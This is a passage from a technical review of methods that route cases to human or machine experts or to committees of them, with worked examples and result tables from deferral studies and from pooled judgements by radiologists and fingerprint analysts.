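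They also tried two methods from crowdsourcing research that select a subset of the workers, and included an already trained classifier as an extra worker. One method ranks the workers by overall accuracy and uses the same few for every case. It scored 67%, because overall accuracy doesn't show which workers know which cluster. The other, CrowdSelect, models each worker's errors separately, picks a committee for each case, and scored 83%.

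When the researchers limited their own system to one expert per point, its accuracy fell to 91%. The system drew the expert at random in proportion to the weights instead of taking the one with the highest weight, so it sometimes picked an expert who was guessing. This makes the result an unfair test of single-expert routing, since the ideal policy for these data is to send each point to a single decision-maker.

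A larger test used 20 simulated experts and about 25,000 Twitter posts, which the system had to label as offensive or not. A dialect-detection program classed about 36% of the posts as African-American English. Fifteen experts were less accurate on those posts, and the other five were less accurate on the rest. Each expert's accuracy was a random number between 60% and 100% on its better group, and between 60% and that number on its worse group.

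Learned weights can increase unfairness if they favour experts who share a bias, so Keswani and colleagues tried two variants. The balanced variant gives the two dialects equal importance in training, however many posts each has. The minimax variant minimises the loss for whichever dialect has the higher loss. They later repeated the comparison with real workers on a smaller set of posts. The table gives the accuracies from both experiments in per cent.

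| | Simulated: all posts | Other posts | African-American English | Real workers: all posts | Other posts | African-American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89 | 86 | 96 | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Learned weights | 92 | 89 | 97 | 85 | 87 | 83 |
| Balanced variant | 94 | 92 | 98 | 84 | 87 | 81 |
| Minimax variant | 98 | 98 | 97 | 85 | 87 | 83 |

With simulated experts, the minimax variant raised accuracy by nine points and cut the gap between the dialects from ten points to one. It did equally well when it sampled only five opinions per post in proportion to their weights. But the classifier had only about 5% of the total weight, so nearly all of the opinions came from experts, even for easy posts. At close to five expert fees per post, the gain is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 50 fees.

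Much simpler methods worked almost as well on these experts. Using the same few most accurate experts for every post scored 96%, well above the plain learned weights. Keswani and colleagues object that this overloads the best experts, and their training procedure randomly ignores each expert's answers 20% of the time to spread the work. But a majority vote of all 20 experts should be right about 99% of the time by their description of the experts, because the errors are independent. That estimate may be a little high, since the same calculation gives 90% for a random committee of five, but such committees scored 84% in the experiment.

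### Real workers in place of simulated experts

For the second experiment, Keswani and colleagues paid 170 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to label 1,471 of the posts, with about ten workers labelling each post. Workers agreed with the reference labels 77% of the time on average, ranging from 38% to 98%. A simple majority vote agreed with the reference labels about 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the learned weights.

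If ten workers with an average accuracy of 77% made independent errors, their majority would be right about 96% of the time. Voting raised the real crowd's accuracy by ten points, about half of the nineteen expected with independent errors. Some of the shortfall may come from the reference labels, which use different categories from those the workers chose among. The most likely explanation for the rest is that many workers misread the same posts.

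The system had little training data, because each worker had labelled only 50 to 100 posts. Committees drawn by weight did no better than the classifier until they had about 60 members. Only about ten of the 170 workers had labelled any given post, so a committee of 60 drawn evenly would include only three or four workers who had labelled it.

The fairness results did not carry over either. The workers' help raised accuracy on both dialects, but the classifier alone was four points more accurate on African-American English than on the other posts, while the combined system was four points less accurate on it. The minimax variant left this gap unchanged and the balanced variant widened it to six points, but the differences between variants may be due to chance, since each of these accuracies has a standard error of two to four points. Of the workers, 92 were more accurate on the other posts,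 75 on African-American English, and three were equally accurate on both.

### When the experts also supply the training labels

All these methods learn from cases with known answers. In a follow-up, *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022), Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi consider an organisation that has no such cases. Their example is a company whose employees label the first job applications and later judge those the classifier passes to them. The router's weights now add up to 1. The system draws a chosen number of experts at random in proportion to their weights, takes a majority vote and treats the result as the true label. It then raises the weights of the experts who agreed with it and lowers those of the rest.

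A vote cannot remove a bias that most of the experts share. Suppose that three quarters of the employees always judge men correctly but guess about women, while the remaining quarter do the reverse. A randomly chosen employee is right about 87.5% of the men and 62.5% of the women. A majority vote of five raises these figures to 98% and 72%, which leaves the gap as wide as before. Keswani and colleagues prove that when training starts from an equally weighted vote like this, further training on the experts' own answers does not narrow the gap. They propose setting the initial weights using outside information about who is likely to judge which cases well, such as the employees' backgrounds.

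### Committees that should contain the best expert

The designer fixes the size of the sampled committees in advance. Verma and colleagues instead let the size depend on how sure the router is. They aim to include the best expert for the case with a probability that the designer chooses, such as 90%, by using conformal inference. This statistical technique sets a threshold using held-out cases, which the system did not see in training. It assumes no particular data distribution, but future cases must resemble the held-out ones.

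Their first version works as follows:

1. For each held-out case, rank the experts by the router's estimate of how likely each is to be right.
2. Add up these estimates from the top of the ranking until the sum includes every expert who got the case right, and record the total.
3. Set the threshold at the total that 90% of the held-out cases do not exceed.
4. For a new case, add experts in order of rank until the running total reaches the threshold, then take a majority vote among them.

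If the estimates for four experts are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first and third got the case right, the recorded total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1.

This version produced far too large committees. The second step has to go down to the lowest-ranked expert who was right, even if that expert was only lucky. Suppose two experts know the answer and eight guess among ten classes. At least one of the two lowest-ranked guessers is right in 19% of cases, so a threshold that covers 90% of cases has to include at least nine of the ten experts.

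The second version, which Verma and colleagues call regularised, judges each expert separately. If s is the router's estimate for an expert, he joins the committee when

s + β(s − κ) > 1 − λ.

On held-out cases, about 90% of the estimates for correct experts exceed the value κ. The term β(s − κ) raises estimates above κ and lowers those below it, which widens the gap between reliable experts and guessers. Verma and colleagues choose the β that gives the smallest committees. They then set λ so that, on average, the committee leaves out at most 10% of the experts who were right. Leaving out a lucky guesser now counts as missing one expert among several, so the committee no longer has to include him and everyone ranked above him.

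Under the formula, for given β, κ and λ, an expert joins the committee if their estimate s exceeds a cutoff of (1 − λ + βκ)/(1 + β). With κ = 0.5, β = 2 and λ = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.53. Of the four experts with estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the first two would join.

Verma and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ten simulated experts. Each expert always classified images from some classes correctly. On the other classes, the experts were always wrong in one experiment and guessed in another. The first version chose committees that were too large in both experiments, especially when the experts guessed. The regularised version chose close to the right number of experts in both.

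With one or two reliable experts, the system with a fixed committee of the five top-ranked experts stayed below 80% accuracy, while the system with the conformal committee reached about 90%. With three or more, the two systems were equally accurate, because three reliable experts are already a majority of the five.

The fixed committee could hardly have outperformed the conformal one, because when only one expert is reliable, it always includes four unreliable ones as well. A comparison with the top-ranked expert alone would have been more informative. When only one expert is reliable, a perfect conformal committee consists of that expert, so the method reduces to single-expert routing. When all ten are reliable, it consults all ten, although any one of them could answer. The experiment is good evidence that unreliable members can ruin a committee's performance, but it provides no evidence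 that several reliable experts do better than one.

The 90% guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it holds only on average over all cases. Verma and colleagues point out that a useless procedure can meet such a guarantee. A procedure that asks every expert in 90% of cases and none in the rest would meet it. Even when the committee includes the best expert, the other members can outvote him.

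### Why routers get worse as the pool grows

The conformal committee ranks experts with the same estimates that a single-expert router uses, so a fault in how the router learns affects both designs. Verma and colleagues' results showed signs of such a fault. As they added increasingly accurate experts to the skin-lesion and galaxy tests, the system trained with the softmax objective sometimes did worse than a classifier with no experts. In their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu and colleagues trace the problem to how training assigns credit.

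The training objective treats the labels and the experts as options in one large classification problem. In each training case it gives credit to the true label and to every expert who was right. The labels therefore have to share the credit with the experts, and the share of label y becomes

P(y | case) / (1 + the sum of all the experts' accuracies on the case).

Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.6 and the next most likely label has a probability of 0.3. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.30/1.8 = 0.17. With ten such experts, it shrinks to 0.30/9 = 0.03. The classifier then has to detect a much smaller difference, and it learns its task badly.

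The remedy, PiCCE (short for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert"), gives credit to only one expert in each training case, the one the model currently scores highest among those who got the case right. The divisor is then 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right. It can't exceed 2, so the gap in the example stays at 0.15 or more however many experts there are. Picking the highest-scoring expert of all, and giving credit only if that expert was right, would be simpler, but a tiny change in the scores could then replace a right expert with a wrong one and make the loss jump. Such jumps defeat a training method that works by small adjustments.

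Liu and colleagues measured the whole system's error, as a percentage, as the pool of experts grew. They tested it on two general photograph collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, with simulated experts, and on MiceBone and Chaoyang, which have labels from real annotators.

| Data | Experts | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 → 20 | 42.7 → 48.0 | 42.1 → 41.3 | 45.8 → 66.6 | 42.4 → 42.3 |
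| CIFAR-100 | 4 → 20 | 18.5 → 21.1 | 18.3 → 18.1 | 19.5 → 22.9 | 19.1 → 18.6 |
| MiceBone | 2 → 8 | 15.2 → 16.7 | 15.2 → 13.4 | 14.9 → 16.7 | 14.1 → 13.0 |
| Chaoyang | 2 → 8 | 1.3 → 3.4 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 1.5 → 2.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

Without PiCCE, every system got worse as experts were added, although an ideal router can always ignore a new expert. The one-vs-all objective, which had given the better estimates of expert accuracy in Verma and colleagues' tests, declined most on ImageNet. PiCCE stopped the decline in all of these comparisons except softmax on Chaoyang. When the simulated experts' specialities overlapped, error rose in most of the tests even with PiCCE, but by about a point at most, far less than without it.

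The proof that PiCCE ends up favouring the best expert assumes that adding this expert to any group raises the chance that at least one member is right by more than adding anyone else would. This assumption can fail when the experts' errors are strongly correlated. For example, if at least one of two weaker experts is right whenever the best expert is, adding the best expert to a group that includes both does not raise that chance, while adding a weaker expert who makes mistakes on different cases might.

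### Learning a committee while the system runs

Some systems have no past cases to train on and must learn about their experts as they go. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) assumes that the system is told after each case which experts were right. Older methods for this setting, such as the EXP4 algorithm, give more weight to experts with good records. In the long run they do as well as the best single expert, but they can miss any further gain from a vote. Liu and Etesami designed two algorithms to find the best committee instead.

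The first algorithm starts with all the experts and gradually removes the weaker ones. It keeps a running estimate of each expert's accuracy, with a margin of error that shrinks as cases accumulate. Once one expert's highest plausible accuracy falls below another's lowest, the algorithm calculates whether the weaker expert, or any expert ranked lower, would improve the majority vote. If not, it drops them all. It can do this quickly because, for independent experts, the best committee with equal votes consists of the top few by accuracy. With 20 experts, only 20 of the more than one million possible committees have that form.

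The second algorithm keeps every expert and looks for the best weights. The log-odds weights are optimal only for questions with two answers, so for other questions the algorithm solves an optimisation problem over every combination of right and wrong experts. The number of combinations doubles with each new expert, and Liu and Etesami acknowledge that the method becomes impractical for large pools.

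In a simulation with 20 independent experts, the ideal committee had nine members and an accuracy of 99.2%. The elimination algorithm reached 98.0% within about 10,000 cases, against 37.0% for a standard algorithm that searches for good combinations without using voting theory. Liu and Etesami also used language models as experts. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the elimination algorithm chose three of five models and reached 81.0%, against 66.4% for the standard algorithm. On school mathematics problems, the weighted vote reached 92.7% with nine models, against 60.4% for the algorithm it was compared with. On yes/no reading questions, it reached 73.5% with five models, against 69.4%. All the comparison algorithms also search for combinations, and the experiments leave out EXP4 and the best single model, so we can't tell how much the committee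 gained over finding the best expert.

Learning this way takes many cases. By Liu and Etesami's formula, about 3,500 scored cases are enough to tell apart, with 95% confidence, two experts whose accuracies differ by ten percentage points. About 350,000 are enough if the difference is one point. These are conservative upper limits, and the simulation needed far fewer cases. Language models can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon, but a dermatologist might need years to see that many lesions.

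Liu and Etesami state that their guarantees hold even when experts' errors are correlated, because the algorithms use only each expert's individual accuracy. But the shortcut of considering only the top few experts is not valid when errors are correlated. Suppose experts A and B are right 80% of the time and always give the same answer, while C and D are right 78% of the time and err independently. The top three are A, B and one of the others, and their majority always follows A and B, so it is right 80% of the time. A committee of A, C and D is right 88% of the time, but the algorithm would never consider it, because it leaves out B, who ranks above C and D.

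Both algorithms also learn one committee for all cases, because they ignore the features of each case. In the earlier example, where three doctors each specialize in a third of the lesions, the algorithms would rate the doctors as equally good and have all three vote. A good router would be more accurate and would require one fee instead of three.

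## Benchmark experiments on how many experts to ask

The simplest form of adaptive consultation asks two experts and calls in a third, the arbiter, only when the first two disagree. On a yes/no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of all three, however strongly the experts' errors are correlated, so the only thing left to measure is how much it saves in fees.

### Two experts and an arbiter

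Suppose that three independent experts are each right 80% of the time, and that the third is asked only when the first two disagree. The first two are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they disagree in the other 32%. The third expert is right in 80% of those disputes, which gives an accuracy of 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.80 = 0.896. This scheme uses 2.32 opinions per case on average. Compared with asking one expert, it adds 1.32 fees per case and raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile once an error costs more than about 14 fees. Always asking all three is worthwhile only once an error costs more than about 21 fees.

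The gain over a single expert has a simple formula when the first two are equally accurate. If they disagree in a fraction D of cases, and the arbiter is right in a fraction a of those disputes,

gain = D × (a − ½).

When the two experts agree, the first expert alone would have given the same answer. When they disagree, exactly one is right, so the first expert would have been right half the time. The formula does not assume independence, and a clinic can measure both D and a from its past cases.

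Correlated errors can lower either D or a. If the experts in the example all give the same answer on half the cases, D falls from 0.32 to 0.16 while a stays at 0.80. The gain halves to 4.8 points, but the system also needs the arbiter half as often, so the threshold rises only to about 24 fees, compared with 42 for a full vote. A low a reduces the benefit more. Disputed cases are often the hard ones, and if the arbiter is right in only 60% of them, with D still at 0.32, the gain is 3.2 points and the threshold is 41 fees. If a is below 50%, the arbiter lowers accuracy, as under Kaniovski's first theorem, where the third expert was right in only a quarter of the disputes.

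Most of the expense comes from the second opinion, which costs a fee in every case. When two experts disagree, an arbiter who is right 80% of the time raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 80%. This is worth another fee if an error costs more than about 3.3 fees.

For the three dermatologists, asking Drs B and C first is cheapest because they disagree least often, in 37% of cases. Having Dr A settle their disagreements then lowers the threshold from 38 fees to about 26, which is still too high to justify a second opinion at a fee of 0.05.

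The same idea extends to larger committees. With up to five independent experts, each 80% accurate, a system that stops as soon as three agree uses 3.63 opinions on average and is right 94.2% of the time. Switching to this system from the two-plus-arbiter scheme is worthwhile once an error costs more than about 29 expert fees. For switching from a full vote of three to a full vote of five, the threshold is 43 fees.

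### Top-k deferral

The arbiter scheme consults the same two people about every lesion and adapts only to their answers. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, instead describes a router that selects experts using only the case itself, and a second model that uses the case to set how many to consult.

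The router scores every option and consults the k options with the highest scores. In one version, the options are an already trained model and the experts. In the other, which *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* introduced, the classifier and the router train together, and the options are the classifier's possible labels and the experts. A selected label always counts as a vote for itself and has no consultation fee.

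The training loss is the sum of the chosen options' separate costs, each of them a penalty for a wrong answer plus a fee:

loss = Σ (αⱼ × [option j is wrong] + βⱼ), summed over the k chosen options.

Suppose three doctors charge 0.05 each, a wrong answer adds a loss of 1, and two of the three diagnose a lesion correctly. The majority is right, so the patient gets the right diagnosis for 0.15 in fees. The summed loss is 1.15 because it also includes the outvoted doctor's wrong answer.

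Because a committee's total is a sum of separate costs, no member affects what another adds, so the best committee of size k consists of the k options with the lowest expected costs. For the lesion, these costs are 0.27 for Dr B, 0.31 for Dr C, 0.35 for Dr A and 0.45 for the classifier. The best single option is therefore Dr B, the best pair is Drs B and C, and the best three are the doctors. Each of these committees contains the smaller ones.

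One trained router can therefore serve every k. The choice of the top k options changes abruptly as their scores change, so training uses a smooth substitute, which raises each option's score with a weight equal to the total cost of the other options. Dr B's weight is 0.31 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.11, and the classifier's is 0.27 + 0.31 + 0.35 = 0.93. The lowest-cost option has the largest weight and ends up with the highest score. The calculation doesn't use k, so a hospital that is short of staff could go from three opinions to one without retraining.

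This training objective was already used to route cases to a single expert. The new part is a proof that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, it also leads to the best committee of any size k, where "best" means having the lowest summed loss. The guarantee gets looser as the committee grows, because the bound on the excess loss is proportional to k.

### A second model for the size of the committee

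The summed loss cannot decide how many experts to ask. Every extra member adds a cost and none ever removes one, so the total is always lowest with a single option. Montreuil and colleagues therefore train a second model, written k(x), where x is the case. It minimises

error of the committee's combined answer + λ × (sum of the members' fees),

where λ sets how much the fees matter. The designer chooses how to measure the error, for example by whether the majority vote is wrong. The training data contain every expert's answer to every case, so the designer can work out whether the top one, the top two, the top three and so on would have been right. The second model learns to predict from the case which size gives the lowest total.

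With λ = 1 and a fee of 0.05, the averages for lesions like the one in the example are:

- Dr B alone: 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27;
- Drs B and C: 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.32, if Dr B's answer stands when they differ;
- all three doctors: 0.167 + 0.15 = 0.317.

The second model should pick Dr B alone. At a fee of 0.01, the totals are 0.23, 0.24 and 0.197, so the model should pick all three. A committee of two is never the best choice here, because its second member can't change the answer.

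This method takes the accuracy of the combined answer into account, unlike the conformal committees of Verma and colleagues, which grow until they are likely to include the best expert. But it fixes the number of experts before anyone has answered, so it can't stop early when the first two agree. Montreuil and colleagues show that their framework includes cascades, which try models in a fixed order and stop at the first one that is confident enough. However, their mathematics assumes that an expert's answer is a fixed function of the case, so a sufficiently good second model could work out in advance where the cascade would stop. This assumption doesn't hold for a dermatologist who feels the lesion, because she learns something that is not in the photograph, and no model given only the photograph can fully predict when she will disagree with a colleague.

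### What the ranking leaves out

The summed loss, like Liu and Etesami's elimination algorithm, does not account for error correlation. Suppose five experts charge the same fee. Three of them trained together, are right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes. The other two are right 78% of the time and err independently. Top-k deferral with k = 3 picks the three who trained together, because each has an expected penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.22 for each of the other two. Their majority vote is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of one of them and the two independent experts would be right 88.3% of the time for the same total fee.

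The second model can partly fix this. It trains on the errors of whole committees, so it can learn that the three like-minded experts do no better than one of them, and cut the committee to a single member. That saves two fees and leaves accuracy at 80%. It cannot reach 88.3%, because it only sets how many experts to take from the top of the ranking, and committees of four and five still include all three like-minded experts, who win every vote.

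Montreuil and colleagues also test a vote weighted by the router's scores, but the weights can't fix the problem either. After perfect training with the logarithmic loss they used, each option's weight is proportional to the total cost of all the options minus its own cost. If a group has one more member than its opponents, its combined weight includes that total one extra time, and its members' own costs can't add up to more than the total. The larger group therefore never has less weight than the smaller one, and the weights do little except break ties.

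In the earlier example of three experts with accuracies of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70, the weights without fees are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.4, so the two weaker experts outvote the strong one whenever they agree on a different answer. With log-odds weights, the strong expert would outvote them. Because training is imperfect, the two kinds of vote may not match exactly, but they nearly do in the experiments.

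### Results with a fixed and a varying number

None of the top-k experiments used human experts. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Montreuil and colleagues simulated six experts, each right 94% of the time on five of the ten classes and guessing on the rest. For street-view house numbers (the SVHN collection), they trained six small neural networks, each on a random fifth of the photographs. For California house prices, they trained six networks on overlapping regions of the state, to imitate estate agents with local knowledge. The "budget" is the average total fee per case.

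| Test | Measure | Number varies by case | Same number for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Majority vote right | 95.53% at a budget of 0.192 | 94.7% at a budget of 0.199 |
| House numbers | Majority vote right, equal budgets | 70.81% | 70.05% |
| House prices | Error of the averaged answer | 8.53 at a budget of 0.095 | 10.08 |
| House prices | Error of the best answer in hindsight | 6.23 at a budget of 0.156 | 6.21 at a budget of 0.200 |

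We can learn little about saving fees from the CIFAR-10 result, because both systems consulted nearly every expert. Montreuil and colleagues list fees for five experts, ranging from 0.05 down to 0.03 and totaling 0.20, but the CIFAR-10 pool had six. If the sixth expert's fee was at most 0.05, consulting all six cost between 0.20 and 0.25. The adaptive system's budget of 0.192 was therefore between 77% and 96% of the cost of consulting everyone.

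The extra accuracy probably also did not justify those fees. If every class has an expert who knows it, a perfect router would send each photograph to one such expert and be right 94% of the time, for a fee of at most 0.05. The committee is 1.5 points more accurate but costs at least 0.14 more. If a wrong answer costs 1, the extra accuracy is worth only 0.015. Real routers make mistakes, but at these prices the committee is the better choice only if the router's accuracy is below about 81%.

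The 0.8-point gain over a fixed number of experts may come partly from a stronger image model, and not only from varying the committee's size. The router was a small image network, while the second model used CLIP, a much larger image model already trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. A model that recognises the object well can pick whichever committee size gives the right vote.

The house-price test is a fairer comparison, because both models were small networks of the same design. The adaptive system's average had an error 15% lower than the average of a fixed number of networks, and it used just under half the resources needed to consult all six. Averaging is less accurate when it includes a network trained on a distant part of the state, and the number of networks trained on data from around a given district varies from place to place. The best single network had an error of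 15.72 over the whole state, but it was used for every district, with no router to pick a network for each one.

The house-number networks made real errors, so they are more informative about error correlation than the simulated experts. Their individual accuracies ranged from 56% to 67%. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, a vote of all six would have been right about 93% of the time. The best majority result was 71.56%, five points above the best single network. Some digits are easy to confuse with each other, so even independent networks would agree on wrong answers more often than the 93% estimate assumes. Still, most of the expected gain did not appear, even though the networks were trained on different random samples.

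On CIFAR-100, by contrast, consulting more of the simulated experts never lowered accuracy. Each expert was right 94% of the time on about 55 of the 100 classes and guessed on the others. Montreuil and colleagues attribute the lack of any decline to the absence of low-quality experts. The guessing must also have helped, since two experts who guess among 100 classes rarely pick the same wrong one.

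The weighted vote scored almost the same as the majority vote. Both had a best score of 95.53% on CIFAR-10, and on the house numbers the weighted vote's best was 71.59%, compared with 71.56% for the majority vote.

### Scores that count any correct answer

Some of the strongest results in these experiments use an any-correct score, which counts a case as solved if at least one consulted expert was right. Montreuil and colleagues call it top-k accuracy. The equivalent for numerical answers is the error of the closest consulted expert, shown in the last row of the table. Neither score can get worse when the system asks more experts, because the larger committee contains the smaller one. Top-k deferral therefore beats single-expert routing on these scores almost entirely by definition.

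The any-correct score can also be much higher than the accuracy a user would get. Three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time have an any-correct score of 99.2%, but their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Two experts who give opposite answers to every yes/no question have an any-correct score of 100%, though their combined answers give the user no information. When the classifier's own labels are among the options, a committee of all ten CIFAR-10 labels would score 100% without asking any expert or paying any fee.

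On the house prices, the best answer in hindsight had an error of 6.23, while the best average the system could produce had an error of 8.53. An any-correct score is a fair measure when someone can easily check which answer is right, for example by trying each of several proposed passwords, but a patient with three conflicting diagnoses has no easy way to check which one is right.

### Combining people with the model

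Top-k deferral can put the model on the committee as one more voter. Other systems treat the combination of people and model as a separate option. For each case, LECODU, a system from the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision, chooses among the model alone, the model together with several people, and people alone. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on LECODU.

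LECODU adapts how many people it asks but picks them at random, which matters when their skills differ. In Chaoyang, a collection of tissue images, the three pathologists match the reference labels 88%, 91% and 99% of the time. A pathologist picked at random matches them about 93% of the time, six points less than the best of the three. Zhang and colleagues also object that systems of this kind control people's workload only through a penalty for asking them, and that a small change in the penalty can produce a system that sends people every case or none.

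Their new system, CL2DC, instead asks at most one expert about each case and chooses which one. With three experts, its router has seven options: the model alone, each expert alone, or each expert combined with the model. When it picks a combination, another network uses the model's probabilities, the expert's answer and the expert's identity to produce new probabilities.

On a yes/no question, combining one expert's answer with the model's may be no better than good routing. Suppose that their errors are independent and that the expert is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. The combined answer is then the model's when its confidence is higher than the expert's accuracy, and the expert's when it is lower. This is the same result as following the more reliable of the two.

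With three or more possible answers, combining the model's and the doctor's opinions can be much more accurate than choosing one of them. Suppose that the model gives melanoma a probability of 0.50, a mole 0.49 and a wart 0.01. A doctor is right 60% of the time, and her mistakes fall equally on the two wrong diagnoses. A router that compares 0.60 with 0.50 sends her the image and uses her answer. But if she says "wart", the probability of a wart is only 3% by Bayes' rule, and melanoma is still the most likely diagnosis at 49%. Using the model's probabilities to correct such answers raises the accuracy from 60% to 69%, with no additional fee. The network in CL2DC has to learn such corrections from data, and it can also learn that a particular doctor overuses one diagnosis.

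CL2DC controls the experts' workload through coverage, the share of cases that the model answers alone. Without some control, a system whose experts are better than its model would send them every case. The designer sets a target coverage, say 60%, and training adds a penalty that grows with the square of any shortfall. The weight on this penalty increases during training.

The usual alternative is to train without a target, sort the test cases by the router's score for deferring them, and pass on as many from the top as the budget allows. Zhang and colleagues point out that this requires having all the cases before deciding any of them, which never happens in a clinic. It can also make comparisons misleading. When they trained CL2DC on Chaoyang with a target of 20% and again with a target of 60%, sorting produced two quite different curves of accuracy against coverage, so a researcher could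 report whichever looked better.

Three of the six datasets used to test CL2DC have labels from real people. Pathologists labelled the Chaoyang images, and eight annotators with accuracies between 84% and 86% labelled the MiceBone images. For the third dataset, three experts with accuracies of about 80%, 89% and 94% read chest X-rays for airspace opacity. The experts for the other three datasets (CIFAR-100, skin lesions and galaxies) were simulated. Zhang and colleagues report that CL2DC was more accurate on all six datasets than earlier methods at the same coverage, including LECODU and the method of Verma and colleagues.

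Two systems with equal coverage can pay for different numbers of opinions, because coverage counts a case as passed on whether one expert sees it or three. LECODU may therefore have used more opinions than CL2DC and still been less accurate. This suggests that choosing the right expert matters more than asking several picked at random, but it leaves open how CL2DC would compare with a well-chosen committee. Another doubt is that the system can learn mistakes that most of the experts share, because Zhang and colleagues assume that no true labels are available for training and instead use a consensus of the experts' answers and the classifier's predictions.

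### Correcting one expert's answer

For numerical predictions, a system can get some of the benefit of a committee from a single paid answer. If the model predicts h and the expert says M, the correction method that Montreuil and colleagues describe in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* gives the final prediction

M + Δ(M − h),

where Δ is a correction function that the system learns from earlier cases.

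A constant Δ removes a steady bias, such as the weather model's. If Δ subtracts a fixed fraction w of the gap M − h, the result is (1 − w)M + wh, a weighted average of the model's prediction M and the expert's prediction h. Suppose their errors are independent and unbiased, with average squared errors of 1 for the expert and 2 for the model. Giving the expert two thirds of the weight reduces the average squared error to (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 2 = 0.67. The second opinion takes no extra work, because the model has already made its prediction.

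The cubic correction has four coefficients, so the adjustment can also depend on the size of the gap. It might barely change an expert's answer when the gap is small and move it much closer to the model's prediction when the gap is large. The system learns one correction from all the experts' past answers and another from each expert's own, then mixes the two according to which has worked better for that expert. This lets it use what it has learned about the other experts to correct a new expert's answers.

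Learning the correction and choosing the expert interfere with each other. Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert can seem not worth consulting. If the system then stops consulting her, it gets no more data to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues calculate a limit on how much of the past error could have come from unfinished corrections, and their router makes an allowance for this in the experts' favour. They prove that the average excess loss per case, compared with the best choice of expert and correction, shrinks towards zero roughly as log T/√T over T cases. The proof assumes bounded errors and a simple linear relation between the known features of a case and the risks.

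### The cost of the training data

The budgets in these experiments cover only the fees for new cases. They leave out the fees for training, where the standard methods need every expert's answer to every case. With five experts and 10,000 training cases, that is 50,000 answers. At a fee of 0.05 each, they cost as much as 2,500 wrong answers. If the finished system saves 0.02 per case after fees, it has to handle 125,000 cases to recover the training fees.

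DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this bill by asking at most one expert about each training case. They assume that the true labels are already known, so the only question is whose answer to buy. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate routers that still fit the data and goes through the cases one at a time:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Measure how much the remaining candidates disagree about that expert on this case.
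3. Buy the answer with a probability that rises with the disagreement.
4. Drop the candidates that now fit clearly worse than the best one.

When all the candidates agree about an expert, another answer from her would add little information, so the system seldom requests one. To keep the data representative, it weights each answer by one divided by the chance of requesting it. With five experts and a request probability of one half, that chance is 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10, so the answer gets a weight of ten.

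In experiments on several data sets, DeSalvo and colleagues matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries, and saved more queries as the number of experts grew. In theory, the number of queries needed can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of training cases, or even as its logarithm if one of the candidate routers is perfect. The analysis assumes that for each case at least one expert is right, which is more likely when the pool is larger and more varied.

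This saving helps single-expert routing much more than committees. Routing requires estimates of how often each expert is right about each kind of case, which can be learned from separate answers. Correlation between experts' errors can be measured only on cases that at least two experts have answered, and a training set with at most one answer per case has none. Training the second model in top-k deferral requires even more answers, because it depends on how committees of every size would have voted. A designer who wants to combine experts must therefore collect several answers for at least some training cases, even if the finished system will usually ask only one expert.

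## Recorded judgements of doctors and volunteers, pooled afterwards

To see how often people are wrong on the same cases, researchers need several people to judge each case, and some projects have collected dozens of judgements per case. The participants don't see one another's answers. The researchers then draw groups of different sizes from the records, combine each group's answers using a set rule, and count how often the result is right.

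In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, 36 professional analysts and 36 novices judged whether the two prints in each of 48 pairs came from the same finger. The researchers then picked three analysts at random, took their majority vote on a pair, and repeated this 2,000 times. They did the same for groups of 5, 7 and so on up to 35. There are 7,140 ways to choose 3 analysts out of 36 but only 36 ways to choose 35, so the results for the largest groups reflect these particular analysts more than analysts in general.

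This design has a big advantage over simulated experts, because people made the errors, and the errors coincide as often as they do in reality. But the members of these groups never talk to each other. In a meeting, one doctor might point out a detail that the others missed, or a senior doctor might talk a junior one out of the right answer. No patient suffers if the participants are wrong, and they don't know that they are one reader of several, which could make them more or less careful.

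### Cancer images and doctors of unequal skill

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooled radiologists' separate judgements of whether to recall women for further tests after a mammogram. They tried a majority vote, a quorum rule, which sets a different threshold, such as two votes out of five, and a weighted quorum, which gives some radiologists' votes more weight. Under all three rules, groups caught more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women than single radiologists did. A single radiologist can catch more cancers by recalling more women, so improving on both counts is a gain in accuracy.

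Radiology Business reports that the gains in *Collective intelligence* levelled off at around nine radiologists. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that specialists' time is expensive, and suggest that many mammograms are clear enough to need no more than two readings.

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, asked when a group of doctors does better than its best member. They used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists, and 4,320 readings of 108 skin lesions by 40 dermatologists. Each doctor had said whether the image showed cancer and how confident he or she was. For groups of three and five, the researchers took a majority vote. For groups of two, three and five, they also tried adopting the most confident doctor's answer.

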